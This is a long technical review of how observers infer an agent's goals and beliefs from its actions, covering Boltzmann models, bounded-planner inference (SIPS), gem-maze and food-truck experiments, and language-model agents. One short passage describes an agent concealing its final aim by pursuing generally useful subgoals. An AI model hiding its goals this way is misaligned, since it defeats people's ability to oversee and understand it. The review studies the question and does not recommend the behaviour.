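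A related method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, applies the exponential to whole trajectories instead of single actions. The probability of a trajectory is the exponential of its total reward divided by Z, the sum of that exponential over every trajectory the agent could have taken. Without that division, a goal that almost any path serves well would seem likely whatever the agent did. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) derives the posterior over goals from this model. Because Z is hard to estimate for each goal, the method trains a network to approximate the posterior directly.

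The standard way to compute the costs for the Boltzmann formula is value iteration. It starts with a guess at the value of every state and updates each guess from the values of neighbouring states until they stop changing. The observer runs it once for each goal and can then look up the probability of any action. This suited Baker and colleagues, whose grid had 153 squares and did not change. A gem maze with 102,400 states, six actions and three goals needs about 1.8 million stored values. Ten more keys or doors would raise that to nearly 1.9 billion, almost all for states the agent never reaches.

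In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how long this computation takes on Doors, Keys and Gems. Standard value iteration often failed to converge after a million rounds, so they used a version that updates randomly sampled states. That version took 3,326 seconds, nearly an hour, to give its first answer, and it assigned each gem a probability of one third whatever the agent did. Their method, which extends its guesses about the agent's plan only as new moves arrive, started in 3.3 seconds. In Intrusion Detection, value iteration took five hours and again did no better than chance.

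They also gave value iteration an unfair advantage by telling it beforehand which states the agent would visit. Three quarters of the way through a trajectory, it ranked the true gem first in 80% of cases but gave it an average probability of only 0.42. The settings probably explain part of this low probability. The gem was worth 1, each step of delay cut its value by a tenth, and the Boltzmann parameter was 1. With these settings, a good step and a bad one differ in value by less than 0.1 when the gem is ten moves away, so the assumed agent moves almost at random. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about speed than about how confident an inverse-reinforcement-learning observer could be.

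An observer doesn't need the whole table, since the formula refers only to states the agent passed through. *NIPE* computes costs on demand with A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising partial plans first and returns a plan with the lowest cost. Twenty steps, with four possible moves at each and three gems, require at most 240 searches, but each search can be slow. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) notes that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and that recognising goals by planning for them is no easier.

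A program can avoid most of the planning by using landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It finds an approximate list of landmarks for each goal beforehand and scores the goal by the share of its list that the agent has completed. In the gem puzzle, picking up the key is a landmark for blue and yellow but not for red. This method takes little compute, but if the agent can reach the key by several routes, none of the steps on the way is a landmark, so the score doesn't change until the agent picks up the key. By then, the Boltzmann observer has almost ruled out red.

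### Where the priors come from

Most studies give every goal the same prior. Ramírez and Geffner did so in their accuracy tests, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later did the same in theirs. *NIPE* instead assumes that agents tend to pursue nearby goals, and makes each goal's prior proportional to 1/C(g), where C(g) is the cost of the shortest plan for reaching goal g.

If blue and yellow in the three-gem example each take twelve moves, including the trip for the key, and red takes four, the priors become 0.6 for red and 0.2 each for blue and yellow. After one step left, the probability of red is 0.17, compared with 0.06 under equal priors. After two, it is 0.03 instead of 0.01. Red's prior is three times that of either other gem, but each step left divides its odds against each of them by about seven, so little more than half a step cancels the advantage. With β at 0.2, it would take nearly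 three steps.

Actions can quickly overturn this kind of prior. In one *NIPE* scene, a gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, a silver one is three steps south and a bronze one is five steps south. Bronze has the lowest prior. After Alice walks four steps south, past the silver, bronze is roughly four times as likely as silver when β is 1. The people in the study also strongly favoured bronze.

When the actions fit two goals equally well, however, the goals' relative probabilities depend only on the prior. If yellow takes sixteen moves and blue twelve, the distance-based prior favours blue by four to three. Once red has been ruled out, the observer should assign 0.57 to blue and 0.43 to yellow until the agent chooses a door. With equal priors, it should assign 0.50 to each. The correct prior depends on how the gem was chosen. Distance matters if the agent chose for itself, but not if the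 experimenter assigned a gem at random. A test that doesn't specify how the gem was chosen can penalise an observer for a reasonable assumption.

The 2025 study by Ying and colleagues, which changed what keys can do, uses equal priors by default. When the gems have different values to the agent, it uses a Boltzmann prior on each gem's reward minus the cost of reaching it. This prior can be far more sensitive to distance. If the rewards were equal and the formula's parameter were 1, red would start about 3,000 times as likely as blue, and the agent would have to take four steps left to make them equally likely. But the study's observer can infer the rewards at the same time, so an agent that walks away from a nearby gem also gives evidence that it values a distant one more.

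A preference for near goals can also come from the likelihood. Zhang and colleagues consider an observer who doesn't know how far the agent has got through its plan. Suppose the observer has seen three steps that fit both a five-step plan and a ten-step one. If the observation is equally likely to end at any point in the plan, including before the first step, the chance that it ends after exactly three steps is one in six for the short plan and one in eleven for the long one. The short plan is therefore more probable even with equal priors. An observer who combined this likelihood with a distance-based prior would favour near goals twice.

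Some observers seem to rely almost entirely on their priors. In May 2026, Gusmão and colleagues published tests of language models on four planning problems. GPT-4o, by then an old model, ranked the true goal first or tied for first 44% of the time when it was given a tenth of the agent's actions, and 45% when it was given all of them. The landmark method improved from 45% to 99%, and the newer GPT-5.4 from 47% to 79%. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o was anchored to what it already associated with each goal, but a model that lost track of long lists of actions could also show this lack of improvement.

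A prior also determines what form a goal can take, which can matter more than the initial probability of each goal. In the second experiment by Baker and colleagues, people watched a complete path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. A model with one fixed goal produced the same inference for every point on the path, and it correlated with people's judgements at only 0.57. A model that allowed the goal to change reached 0.95. In the third experiment, people predicted new paths from old ones, and the best model allowed the alien to visit a subgoal on the way. People became more confident of a subgoal when the detour was longer and when several paths passed through the same spot.

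Baker and colleagues then tested which kind of goal best explained the paths, without using people's answers. In all three experiments, the kind that best explained the paths also best matched people's answers. The researchers suggest that observers may choose their prior by a similar inference from all the paths they watch.

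## Inferring goals from plans that fail

The Boltzmann model fails on one scene from the study by Alanqary and colleagues. An agent that wants the red gem uses its only key on the first of two doors, instead of fetching two more keys, and locks itself out. People who watched this concluded that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they knew it could no longer reach that gem. At the same moment, the Boltzmann model lowered its probability for red and raised it for yellow, because yellow was the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

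The model fails because it treats a gem that is out of reach as infinitely far away. Taken strictly, this means that an agent that wants red has zero probability of opening the door. An agent that wants yellow has no reason to open it either, but the mistake wastes only a move or so. Its probability is therefore low but not zero, and yellow comes out as the more likely goal. People seem to allow for an agent that wants red and hasn't thought about the second door.

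A Boltzmann agent knows the full solution, and each of its mistakes is a separate lapse in carrying it out. An agent that forgets a door instead makes a single mistake in its plan, then follows that plan through many well-chosen steps.

Ramírez and Geffner's approach, which compares the cost of plans, also has trouble with failed plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a version of it on two scenes in which the agent wants the blue gem but locks itself out. In one, the method had ruled out red, but it went back to a probability of one third for each gem when the agent got stuck. In the other, it identified yellow, the only gem still within reach, as the goal.

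Mistakes that the agent can undo also cause problems. In another scene, the agent opens a door on the way to the blue gem, finds that it needs a second key and turns back. The Boltzmann model still rated yellow the most likely goal while the agent was backtracking, because under the model any agent occasionally undoes a step. It also rated red the most likely at the start, without good evidence. This version of the model discounts distant rewards, so a wrong step matters less when the agent's gem is far away. For example, with the values used for these scenes, a discount of a tenth per step and a Boltzmann parameter of 5, an agent choosing between a step towards its gem and a step away chooses correctly 65% of the time when the gem is five steps away, but only 53% when it is twenty steps away. A step that brings the agent closer to all three gems therefore counts as evidence that it wants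 the nearest.

### A planner that looks a short way ahead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced the Boltzmann agent with a boundedly rational planner. This planner looks a limited way ahead, acts on the partial plan, and then plans again. Its mistakes come from its planning, and in the 2020 version it carries out each plan exactly.

Before each search, the planner draws a random budget, which is the number of states it will examine before stopping. The budget follows a negative binomial distribution with parameters r and q. After each state, a random draw favors continuing with probability q, and the planner stops at the r-th draw against continuing. The average budget is rq/(1 − q). With r at 2 and q at 0.95, the values used in most of the tests, the planner examines an average of 38 states in a maze with about 100,000. Very short and very long searches are both rare.

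The planner uses this budget to run a noisy form of A* search. Ordinary A* gives each state s a score f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c is the number of moves to reach s and h is a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal. It always examines the state with the lowest score next. The noisy version picks the next state at random, with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ). When γ is 0.1, a state that looks one move worse is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked, so nearly all the planner's mistakes come from the small budget and the rough estimate of distance. When γ is 0.5, it is only about seven times less likely.

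When the budget runs out, the planner returns the route to the last state it picked. The agent follows this route to the end, or until something unexpected happens, and then draws a new budget and searches again.

The agent wastes the key because of the estimate h, which in the puzzle is the plain distance to the gem, ignoring locked doors. The square behind the first door is close to the red gem, so it looks promising, while the squares near the other two keys look like a detour. A short search will often end behind the door, and the resulting plan uses up the key. If the agent wanted the yellow gem, the same search would rarely lead through that door. Opening the door is therefore good evidence that the agent wants the red gem, even though it puts that gem out of reach.

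Earlier models of short-sighted agents gave no value to anything beyond a fixed number of steps. In this puzzle the only reward is the gem, so such an agent would have nothing to aim for until the gem was within that many steps. The distance estimate gives the agent a direction before it has found a full route.

### How SIPS tracks its guesses

Computing the exact posterior is not feasible because it requires summing over every partial plan the agent might have formed at every step. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) approximates the posterior with a limited set of guesses, called particles, each of which pairs a goal with a partial plan for reaching it.

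1. It draws a goal for each particle from the prior and starts with an empty plan. The accuracy tests used ten particles per gem, or thirty in all.
2. When a new observation arrives, it moves each particle's imagined agent one step along its plan. It runs the planner only for particles whose plan has run out or doesn't cover the current state.
3. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation if the guess were right. The observer allows for slightly blurred vision, so a wrong guess loses weight without dropping to zero. An imagined agent one square away from the real one loses by a factor of about 3,000, and a wrong fact, such as a door that should be locked, by a factor of 19.
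4. If a few particles come to hold most of the weight, it resamples. It draws a new set from the old one in proportion to weight, which copies good guesses and drops bad ones.
5. It can then rejuvenate the set by proposing a change to each particle. One kind of change swaps in a new goal, usually one close to the agent's current position, with a new history to match. The other finds roughly where the imagined path left the real one and plans again from there. A standard acceptance rule decides whether to keep each change, partly by how much better the new guess explains the observations.

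The probability of a gem is the total weight of the particles that have it as their goal.

The second step saves computation because most plans already cover the next move. In the puzzle, SIPS took about 0.7 seconds to process each new observation, compared with about three seconds for the plan-cost method. On efficient attacks in Intrusion Detection, which has twenty goals, the figures were 12 and 381 seconds.

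The fifth step, rejuvenation, matters most for failed plans. If the early moves point to yellow and resampling removes every particle for blue, later evidence can't bring blue back without rejuvenation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used rejuvenation for the scenes with failures and heavy backtracking, but left it out of the accuracy tests because it is slow and hard to tune. Their accuracy figures therefore come from a simpler algorithm than the one that correctly inferred goals from the failed plans.

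### Agreement with people, and accuracy

The comparison with people was a small pilot using ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed. The paper's main text reports eight participants, but the supplement reports five. SIPS correlated with their average judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann baseline, even though the baseline was given in advance the states the agents would visit and the researchers had chosen its noise setting to bring its answers closer to people's. In the scene where the agent turns back for a second key, the correlations were 0.99 for SIPS and 0.80 for the baseline. Both people's judgements and SIPS's estimates changed sharply at that moment. SIPS places the randomness in the plan, so one surprising move can make a whole plan implausible at once, whereas the Boltzmann model's estimates shift a little with each step.

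SIPS has a smaller advantage in accuracy. The table shows how often each method ranked the true gem first in the puzzle after one quarter, one half and three quarters of a trajectory.

| Method | Efficient trajectories | Inefficient trajectories | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPS | 0.73, 0.73, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 |
| Boltzmann baseline that knew the states in advance | 0.50, 0.67, 0.87 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 | 0.44, 0.60, 0.80 |
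| Plan-cost method | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.83 | not given |

SIPS did well early but didn't improve as evidence came in, probably because it couldn't restore a gem it had dropped from consideration. The plan-cost method beat it at five of the six points. A method can rank the true goal first by a very small margin. Halfway through the efficient Taxi trajectories, the plan-cost method scored a perfect 1.00 even though it gave the true destination an average probability of only 0.36, compared with 0.33 for a blind guess. But three quarters of the way through the gem trajectories, it also gave the true gem a higher average probability than SIPS did, at 0.81 against 0.70 on efficient trajectories and 0.64 against 0.54 on inefficient ones.

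Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that accuracy alone can mislead because it doesn't show whether a method's probabilities are well calibrated or change when people's do. They add that most of the worlds they tested have no irreversible failures. Both points are fair, but they mean that the evidence for SIPS is its speed, the similarity of its inferences to people's, and a few hand-made scenes of failure.

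### Separating bad plans from slips

The 2021 study by Alanqary and colleagues tested more carefully whether the model's inferences resemble people's. It kept the bounded planner and added execution errors, so that at each step the agent has a small probability of doing something other than what it planned. The researchers recruited twenty people online and paid them according to the probability they assigned to the gem the agent wanted. After excluding two, they compared the other eighteen with several models on sixteen trajectories. These covered efficient routes, permanent failures, slips and short-sighted plans.

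The full model was compared with a Boltzmann agent and two "lesioned" models, one without planning mistakes and one without execution errors. The full model matched people best overall, with a correlation of 0.87, and on both kinds of planning mistake. The Boltzmann agent and the model without planning mistakes did slightly better on slips, but much worse when the plan was at fault. Slips look like random noise, so a model that treats all mistakes as random noise handles them well. The model without execution errors was weak on slips instead.

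The researchers chose each model's settings to maximise its correlation with the same answers they then used to judge it. This favours models with more settings to adjust, and the full model had 24 combinations while the Boltzmann agent had six. As a check, they compared the models across all their settings, and the full model did better at nearly all of its 24 combinations. The Boltzmann agent fitted best at 0.125, the lowest value they tried, so an even lower value might have fitted better. At 0.125, an agent choosing between a good step and one that adds two moves picks the good one only 56% of the time. The Boltzmann agent could therefore account for the failed plans only if its moves were almost random.

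A second experiment used Block Words, with 27 people in the final analysis. The agent could also mix up its goal and misspell a word. Once the agent had stacked "paer", people were confident that it wanted "pear", while the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because spelling it from there takes fewer moves. The full model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.86. People correctly identified slips as slips only 20% of the time but still judged the goal well, so an observer can apparently discount a mistake without being able to say what it was.

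Some recent work still makes the simpler assumption instead of modeling bounded planning. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (July 2025) applies a Boltzmann rule to the agent's estimated costs in the world as the agent believes it to be. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) does model bounded planning, for robots that learn from a few demonstrations, and allows for mistakes in both the choice of steps and the physical path.

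### Testing a model on its own mistakes

Conference reviewers of the 2020 paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues objected that its inefficient trajectories came from the same planner, at the same settings, that SIPS assumed. One reviewer called this circular, comparing it to generating data from a mixture of bell curves, fitting bell curves to the data and concluding that bell curves are all anyone needs. Others asked what would happen if the agent planned differently or were a person. A fourth reviewer suspected that the noisy search could loop forever rather than find poor plans quickly.

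Zhi-Xuan and colleagues responded by testing SIPS on agents that broke its assumptions, and several reviewers raised their scores. Three quarters of the way through a trajectory, SIPS ranked the true gem first in 79% of the puzzles that five people had solved, compared with 80% for optimal agents and 58% for Boltzmann agents. In Block Words, it was right 43% of the time when the agent estimated distance very crudely, by counting the parts of the goal still missing.

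That last figure seems to result from the agent's behaviour, which was too erratic for SIPS to infer its goal, rather than from the wrong assumption. The supplement reports that SIPS did even worse when it correctly assumed the crude estimate. The next table separates the two problems by comparing an observer that knows how the agent plans with one that doesn't.

| World | How the agent plans | Observer assumes the same | Observer assumes otherwise |
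|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, Keys and Gems | Examines 19 states on average | 0.80 | 0.60 (assumes 38) |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | Examines 8 states on average | 0.73 | 0.53 (assumes 38) |
| Block Words | Crude estimate of distance | 0.37 | 0.43 (assumes the better estimate) |
| Block Words | Better estimate of distance | 0.77 | 0.33 (assumes the crude one) |

In the puzzle, overestimating how far the agent looks ahead lowered the observer's accuracy by 20 percentage points. In Block Words, assuming that the agent used the wrong estimate of distance lowered accuracy by 44 points in one direction and not at all in the other. Other mismatches, such as a different amount of noise in the search, had much smaller effects. The observer therefore needs to know some of the agent's planning habits more accurately than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open whether people need such knowledge too.

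The result on human players is the most reassuring, but the 79% seems to cover only successful attempts. The researchers recorded a player's moves once the player reached the gem, and players could abandon a puzzle that had become impossible. The figure is also almost the same as the one for optimal agents, so the players may have made few mistakes. One reviewer asked the researchers to report whether players had made mistakes, but the paper doesn't include this information. It remains unknown how well SIPS infers the goals of real people who lock themselves out.

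The circularity objection is weaker against the 2021 study, which compared the model's inferences with people's. But the researchers designed the failures around a planner that ignores doors. The model might not fit other failures as well, such as forgetting where a key was or misreading the map. An official recommended accepting the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues on condition that they acknowledge the risk of modelling the wrong planner. They say in their results that the model cannot capture all aspects of human planning, but they don't mention this in their section on limitations.

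### Why behaviour alone is not enough

In the opening scene, the inferred goal depends on the assumed planner. From the same moves, one model infers a careless agent that wants red, and the other infers a competent agent that wants yellow but slipped. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem has no general solution, even for an observer that knows what the agent would do in every possible state. The observer must split that behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the agent's irrationality.

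Any behaviour is consistent with any reward function if the planner is unknown, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. An agent that walks to the red gem might want nothing and be following a fixed routine. It might want each step for its own sake, or it might hate every step and always choose what it hates most. Watching the agent in more mazes doesn't rule out these explanations, because they fit its behaviour in every maze.

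Preferring the simplest explanation can't rule out the odd explanations above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and the odd ones contain almost nothing else, so they are close to the shortest possible.

A preference for simpler explanations also cannot rule out a reversed one. Suppose an agent acts as if it wants the red gem and plans slightly carelessly. Its actions would also fit an agent that wants to avoid the red gem but plans so badly that it always does what a slightly careless seeker would do. This second explanation is practically as short as the first because it adds only two minus signs, one to the goal and one to the planning. A helper that accepted the second explanation would keep the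 agent away from the gem.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show that opposite goals can lead to the same action. Alice holds a strong hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. They suggest that examining her internal decision procedure might show which goal she has, provided that its parts mean what they appear to mean. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, however, argues that even an agent's full algorithm would not reveal its reward function or how rational it is.

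*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives a simpler case. An agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses a different button. The agent may like whichever button the switch selects. Or it may like only the first button, in which case the switch has overridden its wishes. Whether the outsider has harmed the agent depends on which reading is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones, because it must specify every human bias in detail and people disagree about what counts as rational. This part of their argument is weaker than the rest. It could be wrong if the shortest way to describe what people do is to describe what they want and how they plan, because the "fixed routine" would then contain the sensible explanation. But that would only make the two about equally simple,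 and the reversed explanation would still be as short as the sensible one.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer can't learn these from observation. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The eighteen people who agreed on the red gem presumably relied on them.

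The rules of the gem puzzle include such assumptions. The agent wants to hold exactly one of three or four gems, which excludes an agent that wants nothing, enjoys walking or is avoiding a gem. The observer also assumes that the agent plans towards its goal, however badly, which excludes the reversed planner. SIPS also assumes a particular spread of search budgets and a particular estimate of distance. In the simplest version, the agent sees the whole maze correctly, so a false belief can't explain a detour.

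These restrictions give a unique posterior, which the experimenter can check against the gem they chose as the agent's goal. Tests of the puzzle can therefore show that an observer's assumptions fit the agents it watched, but not that they would fit a person outside the maze, whose goal nobody assigned.

### Agents that pick up useless keys

The observed agent can now be a language model, whose mistakes may not resemble a person's. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a model OpenAI released in 2025. The model was given the whole grid as text and had to move to a goal square. When the route passed through a locked door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

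The researchers then removed the door and left the key in place. The agent still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the rest took it towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in matching grids without the key. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance, so a general sensitivity to layout doesn't explain the result. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

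This weakens one of the puzzle's main clues. Suppose an agent that wants a red gem in the open still picks up a key 17% of the time, while an agent that wants a blue or yellow gem behind a door always does. With equal priors, the probability of red after the agent picks up the key is about 0.08. An observer that expected nobody to fetch a useless key would put it close to zero. The steps leading to the key add little evidence, because an attraction to keys would explain all of them. The 17% comes from grids with no doors, so the rate in a gem maze could be different.

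Neither of the main agent models predicts this pattern. A Boltzmann agent is equally likely to make any of several equally bad moves, and the bounded planner's mistakes lead towards its gem. To infer GPT-OSS-20B's goal correctly, an observer would need to add an attraction to keys to its model of the agent. The observer could treat that attraction as a planning fault or as a second thing the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the observer can't tell which is right from the agent's moves.

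The reverse problem arises with keys that are useful for every goal. *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable* (2022) argues that agents with very different aims will often pursue the same generally useful subgoals, so these subgoals don't reveal the final aim. An agent that wants to hide its aim could spend most of its time on them, which in the puzzle would mean collecting every key before approaching any door.

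Backtracking can mislead an observer too. People often backtrack because they overlooked something when planning. But when Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid until the agent came near, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model in late 2025, both backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. Their written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step, with very little about earlier moves. An observer that attributed each reversal to a forgotten key would infer plans that the agent never made.

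In the fully visible grids, the agent may instead have made some of its mistakes by heading sensibly for its goal in a maze it had slightly misread. Arghal and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps had about 70% of squares correct and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average would have been right on the reconstructed one. But an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, and altering the model's activity where the probe read it did not change the agent's moves.

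## Inferring what the agent believes as well as what it wants

Many combinations of belief and desire can explain the same action. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) illustrates this with Harold, who crosses campus on a Sunday morning, reaches for the library door and finds it locked. He probably wants a book and wrongly thinks the library opens on Sundays. But he may have expected it to be closed and needed the book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box.

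In the basic gem puzzle, the agent can see the whole maze, so the observer does not have to work out what it believes about the maze. If part of the maze is hidden, an agent that walks towards a closed room may want what is in there, or may only think that the thing it wants is there. *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences* (Richardson, Baker and colleagues, 2012) compares the observer's task to solving one equation with two unknowns.

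### Partial observability

A world is partially observable for an agent if the agent can't tell what state the world is in from what it can perceive. The agent then has to act on its belief, which most models represent as a probability for each possible state. When the agent sees something new, it revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so states that conflict with what it sees become very unlikely or impossible. The standard model of planning under these conditions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A good plan in a POMDP can include going somewhere just to look.

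The observer must now give a probability to each pair of goal and belief. Write g for the goal, b₁ for the agent's belief at the start, and b₂ to bₜ for its later beliefs, which follow from b₁ and from what the agent has seen on the way. Each belief includes the agent's own position, which it always knows. Then

P(g, b₁ | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g, b₁) × P(a₁ | b₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | bₜ, g)

The observer finds the probability of a goal by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs of goal and belief that contain it, and finds the probability of a belief the same way.

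Inferences about what an agent believes and what it wants depend on each other. Suppose an agent could eat at a nearby food truck, but first walks ten extra steps to check whether a better one has parked round the corner. If each step costs one unit and the better truck is worth 20 units more, the check is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the chance of finding that truck is above one half. If the better truck is worth 80 units more, any chance above one in eight is enough. The detour therefore shows that the agent had a fairly strong belief or a very strong preference, and the observer needs other evidence to tell which.

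Considering pairs of beliefs and desires also adds a lot of computation. The 2011 model by Baker and colleagues allowed seven levels of desire for each of three trucks, or 343 combinations, and paired each combination with a range of starting beliefs. For every combination of desires, it had to solve a planning problem that included the value of looking around. There is no efficient general method for solving POMDPs exactly, but approximate methods work well on small campuses.

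### The food-truck study

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) compared a model of this kind with people's judgements. Participants watched animations of a student leaving his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and one may stay empty. In the main scene, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

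Passing the Korean truck suggests that he hopes to find one of the other two. He then turns away from the Lebanese truck, which leaves the Mexican truck as the one he was hoping for. So people judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had expected the Mexican truck to be in the far spot. The Mexican truck never appears in the scene, so an observer that considers only visible objects as possible goals can't give this answer.

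Sixteen people used seven-point scales to rate how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The researchers built 78 scenes by varying the buildings, the trucks present, the starting point and the path. They left five out of the analysis because the student took a needlessly long route that no belief or desire in the model could explain.

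The model has one part for each step from the world to an action. The first works out what the student can see from where he stands, the second revises his belief, and the third chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule, with a small cost for every step. The researchers compared it with three rivals:

- *TrueBelief* assumes that the student knows where every truck is.
- *NoCost* treats walking as free.
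- *MotionHeuristic* has no mental states. It predicts ratings from cues such as movement towards a truck, using weights fitted to people's answers.

In a second experiment, 176 people had to infer the state of the world from the student's path. The student preferred an Afghani food cart to a Burmese one and a Burmese cart to a Colombian one, and either of the first two might be closed. Participants knew this, but not which cart stood in which of three places. In one scene, the student sees the north spot, goes to look at the west, and returns to eat at the north. The north cart must be the Burmese one, because he left it to look for something better and then settled for it. The Afghani cart must be in the west and closed, since otherwise he would have gone on to check the east. Most people and the model gave this answer.

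The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings. Each value is the median over 100,000 random splits of the scenes, with the model's settings fitted on one part and tested on the other.

| Model | Desires, first experiment | Beliefs, first experiment | Cart locations, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
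| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief cannot represent a mistaken student, so it predictably failed at inferring his beliefs. It also did worse at inferring what he wants, because an observer that ignores beliefs will misjudge the student's desires whenever he goes looking for a truck that isn't there.

The belief ratings alone don't show that people reason about minds, because MotionHeuristic predicted them as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues reply that MotionHeuristic's predictions fall into two clusters with little variation within each. Stronger evidence against MotionHeuristic is that it did worse than the full model on desires, and also in the second experiment, even with 48 adjustable weights there.

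The 0.91 correlation for desires is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the scenes fall into only seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and turning back. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions had no reliable correlation with people's ratings of desire. Those ratings hardly varied within a type, so there was little left to predict, but the model still got only seven patterns right rather than 73. For beliefs, the model predicted some of the differences within types. The 2011 paper, which seems to describe the same first experiment, reports that many participants found it confusing when an animation stopped partway.

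Richardson and colleagues gave a simpler version to 103 children aged three to six and to 54 adults. A bunny knocks three fruits off a tree. Two roll behind a wall, and one of those then falls off the platform. In the most important version, the bunny passes the fruit it can see, looks behind the wall, finds one fruit there and comes back for the first, so its favourite is presumably the missing one. The younger children tended to name the fruit the bunny ended up with, and the missing fruit became a more common answer with age. When the bunny took the fruit behind the wall, age made no significant difference. A model with desires but no beliefs fits the younger children's answers, but under that model the bunny has no reason to look behind the wall.

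Researchers built the food-truck model by hand for one campus. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) observe that probabilistic models are still the dominant way to formalise theory of mind, but each covers a particular agent in a particular task. They propose a programming language with words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", which modellers can use to write a new model for each situation. General-purpose language models don't have to be built for each situation, but the best one that Ying and colleagues ran on the food-truck scenes in June 2025, since superseded, scored only 0.52 on beliefs.

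### Sentences about belief in the gem puzzle

The food-truck ratings cover three possible beliefs, but people make much more complicated statements about what others think. Ying and colleagues studied how people judge such statements, using the version of Doors, Keys and Gems with closed boxes. In their first eighteen scenes, the player knows what the boxes contain, so an observer who doesn't know is also unsure what the player believes.

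Each scene came with two sentences, such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." Some sentences contained "not", "and" or "or". One hundred people each saw nine scenes. At several points they ticked every gem that was likely to be the goal and rated the sentences from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true).

To rate the same sentences, the model first needs them in a form that a program can check. A language model, given a few worked examples, translated each into PDDL with an added "believes" operator. The sentence about box 1 becomes

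(believes player (exists (?k - key) (and (iscolor ?k red) (inside ?k box1))))

In words, the player believes that some key k is red and is inside box 1. The program then removes the outer "believes player" and checks the remaining formula against every combination of gem and box contents. The score is the total probability of the combinations that make the formula true. If the combinations with a red key in box 1 have a total probability of 0.2 after the player's latest move, the sentence scores 0.2. This shortcut works only because the player is always right about the boxes. The language model only translates, and the probabilities come from inverse planning.

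In one scene, inferences about the player's goal and beliefs change together. The player picks up a blue key near a blue door that guards the square and hexagonal gems, so people and the model rate those two gems as the most likely goals. The player then walks past the door towards boxes 2 and 3. This makes it more likely that the player wants the circular gem, which needs a red key, and believes that one of those boxes holds a red key.

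The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for sentences. An observer that assumed the player always moves closer to its gem scored 0.17 for goals and at most 0.19 for sentences. A similarly crude rule did well in the 2009 experiment, which had no keys or doors, so adding them makes a difference. An observer that could see inside the boxes scored 0.64 for sentences, because it was right from the start, whereas people had to wait for the player's moves.

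The 0.92 correlation depends on the probability each sentence is given before the agent moves. If a box can be empty, hold a red key or hold a blue key, and all contents are equally likely, "a red key in box 1" starts at 1/3. "A red key in box 1 or box 2" starts at 5/9 because it is true in more cases. With these starting probabilities, the correlation was 0.86. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers started every sentence at one half, so that each score reflected only how far the moves supported the sentence. People apparently won't say that someone believes something without some evidence for it, even if it is likely anyway. Ying and colleagues call this reasonable, though not Bayesian in the orthodox sense. A system that reported the correct probability of each sentence would therefore match people somewhat less well.

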